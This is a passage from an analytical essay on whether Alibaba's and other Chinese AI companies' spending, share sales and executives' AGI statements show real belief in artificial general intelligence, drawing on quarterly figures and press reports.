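Meanwhile, the meaning of AGI kept changing. In February it was AI with 80 percent of human capabilities. In September it was a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, meant to free people from 80 percent of routine work. In November, according to Zhang (2025), in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*, Wu used AGI as the name of the second stage and said it had already arrived. In nine months, AGI had gone from Alibaba's goal to a description of its existing products. If AGI in the February sense had arrived, it should have started to replace wages on a huge scale. But almost a year later, Alibaba's AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in a quarter, less than 7 percent of the group's revenue.

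Wu also changed his economic argument in his next annual speech, in September 2026. He said that machines would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much thinking as people, according to 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型，2032年阿里云数据中心规模将超20GW* (2026) ("Alibaba CEO Wu Yongming Plans New Models of 5 to 10 Trillion Parameters"). He argued that replacing existing work alone could not create a new era, and compared AI coding to the electric lights of 1882, which only replaced candles and oil lamps. Washing machines and air conditioners came later.

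The history is sound and a better guide to how new technologies pay off than the wage argument was. But it also weakens the wage argument, which valued AGI by the existing work it would replace. If the most important products have yet to appear, nobody can estimate what they will earn, so investors can check even less of the 2026 version than of the 2025 one.

### What Alibaba has spent

Spread evenly, the three-year plan comes to about 31.7 billion yuan a quarter. Alibaba has spent at or well above that pace, according to its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) and 饶's (2026) *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* ("Cloud Profit Doubles, Ten Billion for Qwen, Alibaba's Q3 Capital Spending at 50.477 Billion").

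| Quarter ending | Capital spending | Compared with an even pace |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 38.7 billion yuan | 1.2 times |
| September 2025 | about 31.5 billion yuan | 1.0 times |
| June 2026 | 67.7 billion yuan | 2.1 times |
| September 2026 | 50.5 billion yuan | 1.6 times |

These four quarters add up to about 188 billion yuan, half of the plan. The two quarters that fall between these must have taken the total well past half, assuming most of the money went to AI and cloud equipment. Part of the increase reflected higher prices for chip components rather than more computing.

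At first, Wu's promises grew with the spending. In November 2025 he said there would be no AI bubble for three years and that 380 billion yuan now looked a bit conservative, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*. In September 2026 he promised more than 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2032. Two months later he said Alibaba might lower its long-term targets because governments had changed their rules on computing. He expected cloud revenue to grow 30 to 45 percent in the following year, down from 53 percent in the latest quarter. Caixin reports that Alibaba expects to get most of its new AI computing after 2027 from T-Head, its chip-design business.

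In September, the path to superintelligence was supposedly getting clearer. The supply of chips, rather than anything Wu said about that path, explains the change in November. A company's budget can therefore fall while its belief in AGI stays the same, or rise because components cost more.

Alibaba has also changed how it funds its spending. Between April and December 2024 it spent about $11.3 billion buying back its own shares, which companies often do when they have more cash than good uses for it. In the June quarter of 2026 it spent only $162 million on buybacks, and 44.7 billion yuan more flowed out of the business than came in. In August it sold new shares for HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion), days after reporting a 75 percent fall in profit (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alibaba is raising $10.2bn and spending all of it on AI*). At the June quarter's rate, the proceeds would cover about three months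 of capital spending.

Alibaba's shares fell 8 percent on the next trading day, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba shares fall 8% after $13b Hong Kong share sale* (2026). That drop is weak evidence of investors' faith in AGI, because Alibaba had priced the new shares 8.4 percent below the market and the old ones moved toward that price. The longer decline before the sale is better evidence. The shares had lost about a fifth of their value since the previous November, though weak online shopping was probably part of the reason.

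### Whether the spending needs AGI

In August 2026 Wu told analysts that spending on AI computing pays for itself within three years, and might eventually do so in two, according to 界面新闻's *阿里吴泳铭：AI算力Capex投资回报确定性非常高，Capex投入三年内回本* (2026) ("Alibaba's Wu Yongming: Returns on AI Computing Are Highly Certain"). Alibaba put about 120 billion yuan into AI and cloud infrastructure in the year to September 2025, so recovering that in three years would require about 40 billion yuan a year in cash.

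A year later, the cloud division's annualized adjusted profit was about 19 billion yuan higher. That figure is after depreciation, the charge companies take as equipment wears out. If the equipment lasts five years, its depreciation is 24 billion yuan a year, and adding that back gives 43 billion. Wu's claim is therefore plausible, although the calculation favors Alibaba because equipment it bought later also contributed to the profit.

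A three-year payback would justify the data centers even if AGI never arrived. The payback would come from carmakers, banks, biotechnology companies and other model developers, who rent computing for present needs. Wu's target of more than $100 billion in yearly cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030 does not obviously need AGI either. Alibaba's cloud revenue was running at about $36 billion a year in late 2026, so reaching $100 billion would take growth of about 29 percent a year, or somewhat more because the $36 billion includes sales within the group.

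Alibaba reports its model laboratories and AI apps as a separate division, which took in 4.4 billion yuan in the September quarter and lost 10.5 billion. Over six months the division lost 24.4 billion yuan, while the e-commerce business made a profit of 78.6 billion. E-commerce profits are in effect funding the company's pursuit of superintelligence. They are also funding free chatbot use, since Alibaba attributes part of the loss to the rising cost of running its Qwen app, so the loss overstates how much goes to research.

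### Companies without a shopping business

Start-ups have no such profits to draw on. In early 2025 ChinaTalk found that Zhipu had received $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent, and Moonshot $1 billion from Alibaba. None of the major Chinese start-ups with a known valuation was worth more than $3.3 billion, while OpenAI was worth $300 billion. The Chinese founders talked about AGI at least as ambitiously as Wu did. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March.

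Start-ups rely on the promise of future AI partly because Chinese customers pay little for today's models. At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Yao Shunyu of Tencent explained why companies can charge a premium for the best models. If an engineer has ten tasks a day and one model gets nine right while another gets five, fixing the weaker model's five failures costs more than using the better model. But according to Geopolitechs, Yao thought that China's market for business software was less mature than America's and that companies were less willing to pay. Lin Junyang of Alibaba added that Chinese customers did not yet use coding models on the enormous scale that American customers did. Zhipu had a similar experience with consumers in 2023, when it launched a chatbot alongside a dozen others and none of them attracted as many users as expected.

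Zhipu and MiniMax have since listed in Hong Kong, which gave them access to much more capital. In September 2026, Zhipu raised 33.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion), more than 14 times what Alibaba and Tencent had given it. It pledged to spend 60 percent of this, about 20 billion yuan, on recursive self-improvement. That is not much less than Alibaba's AI division lost in six months. This is the closest Chinese case to investors directly funding a theory of how AI will advance, although the money is not solely for pursuing AGI, because the program also covers infrastructure that makes Zhipu's existing models cheaper to run.

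In early 2025, DeepSeek had no outside investors, and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, paid for everything. Because nobody had bought a stake, estimates of its value ranged from $1 billion to $10 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained that Chinese venture capitalists wanted quick returns and hesitated to back real innovation. Liang was spending his own fund's money and had little to gain from impressing investors, so his stated goal of AGI is better evidence of sincere belief than the same statement from a company about to sell shares. He still had a practical reason to state it, since an ambitious goal appeals to the ambitious engineers he needed to recruit.

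### AGI as a fundraising term

Zhu Songchun of BIGAI thinks most of this talk is insincere. In an interview that Geopolitechs transcribed, he said that most people at companies who discuss AGI have done no deep research on it and are "entrepreneurs who try to use AGI as a term for fundraising". He is extending his criticism of the American story of general AI to companies in general, and his own 2023 appeal for state money weakens both arguments.

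The charge fits start-ups that depend on each new funding round better than it fits DeepSeek or Alibaba. DeepSeek was not raising money when Liang named AGI as its goal. Alibaba had plenty of cash when Wu first made the wage argument, and it did not sell shares for another 18 months, although a chief executive always has some interest in a higher share price.

A motive to raise money makes a forecast less informative, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false. A drug company that needs money for a trial has reason to praise its drug whether or not the drug works. Suppose that 90 percent of executives who believe in AGI would tell investors it is coming, and that 80 percent of those who don't believe in it would say the same. An investor who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that an executive believes in AGI should raise that estimate only to 53 percent after hearing the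 claim. The investor has learned almost nothing about what the executive believes and even less about whether AGI is coming. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as what the models can do.

By the same reasoning, an executive who plays down AGI deserves more attention when doing so could hurt the company's business. Robin Li of Baidu said that the most powerful AI of the day was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to reach it. Baidu sells large models, so Li had a commercial reason to say the opposite. But he may also have wanted to steer customers toward applications, and Baidu had by then lost much of its early lead, which gave him some reason to play down the race. Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI went further and scaled back development of its own foundation models.

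In early 2024 the investor Zhu Xiaohu called believers in AGI delusional and saw no point in talking to China's generative-AI start-ups. A year later he said that DeepSeek was "almost" making him believe in AGI. DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could build an excellent model cheaply, which is a good reason to reconsider investing in Chinese AI companies. It is a weaker reason to expect human-level AI, because reaching a known level of ability at lower cost does not show how much further AI can advance. An investor could therefore back these companies while remaining undecided about AGI, which is consistent with Zhu's "almost".

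### The gap with American spending

ChinaTalk's Skeptic compared Alibaba's three-year plan, which averages $17.5 billion a year, with what American companies spent in 2024: $77.8 billion at Amazon, $75.6 billion at Microsoft and $52.6 billion at Google. Alibaba has since doubled that rate, spending $17.5 billion between April and September 2026. Even at $35 billion a year, it was spending less than half of what Amazon spent in 2024. The gap in 2026 is presumably wider, since the American companies have also raised their spending.

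Alibaba also plans to have less data center capacity than Microsoft. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”* ("Wu Yongming Must First 'Find Work' for 20GW") cites estimates by Goldman Sachs and others that Alibaba Cloud now has 4 to 6 gigawatts, and a Bloomberg report that Microsoft plans to have 38 by 2032. Alibaba's target was 20 gigawatts, about half of Microsoft's, and Wu has since warned that he might cut it. The difference in computing power will be larger if Alibaba has to use less efficient chips, because gigawatts measure electricity.

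Alibaba is spending heavily for its size, though, with capital spending equal to 22 percent of revenue in those six months. Wu expects investment to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive only after that. The finance chief, Toby Xu, was more cautious on the day of the November results, telling investors that the company would aim for positive cash flow as early as possible, Yicai reports. ChinaTalk's Skeptic had argued that China was short of investors willing to bet on AGI, rather than short of chips. Alibaba's actions since then point more to a chip shortage, because it raised the money and then had to reconsider its plans when the rules on computing changed.

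### What spending reveals

Alibaba stopped buying back its shares, which shareholders like, and began selling shares to pay for more computing. This is good evidence that its managers expect strong demand for AI, because spending is harder to fake than a speech. It does not show whether they expect AGI. The same chips can train a more general model or answer shoppers' questions, and a company that expected only to answer shoppers' questions would still have bought many of them.

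How a company divides its computing between research and customers would be a better sign of its expectations. A laboratory that expected AGI within a few years would keep a large share of its chips for research, even while paying customers were waiting. In January 2026, Lin said that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's computing, which is typical of a cloud business. The losses at Alibaba's AI division show more willingness to spend on an uncertain future, but the company does not say how much of that money goes to new models and how much to running a popular app. That breakdown would be better evidence of Alibaba's belief in superintelligence than another road map, and investors could ask for it.
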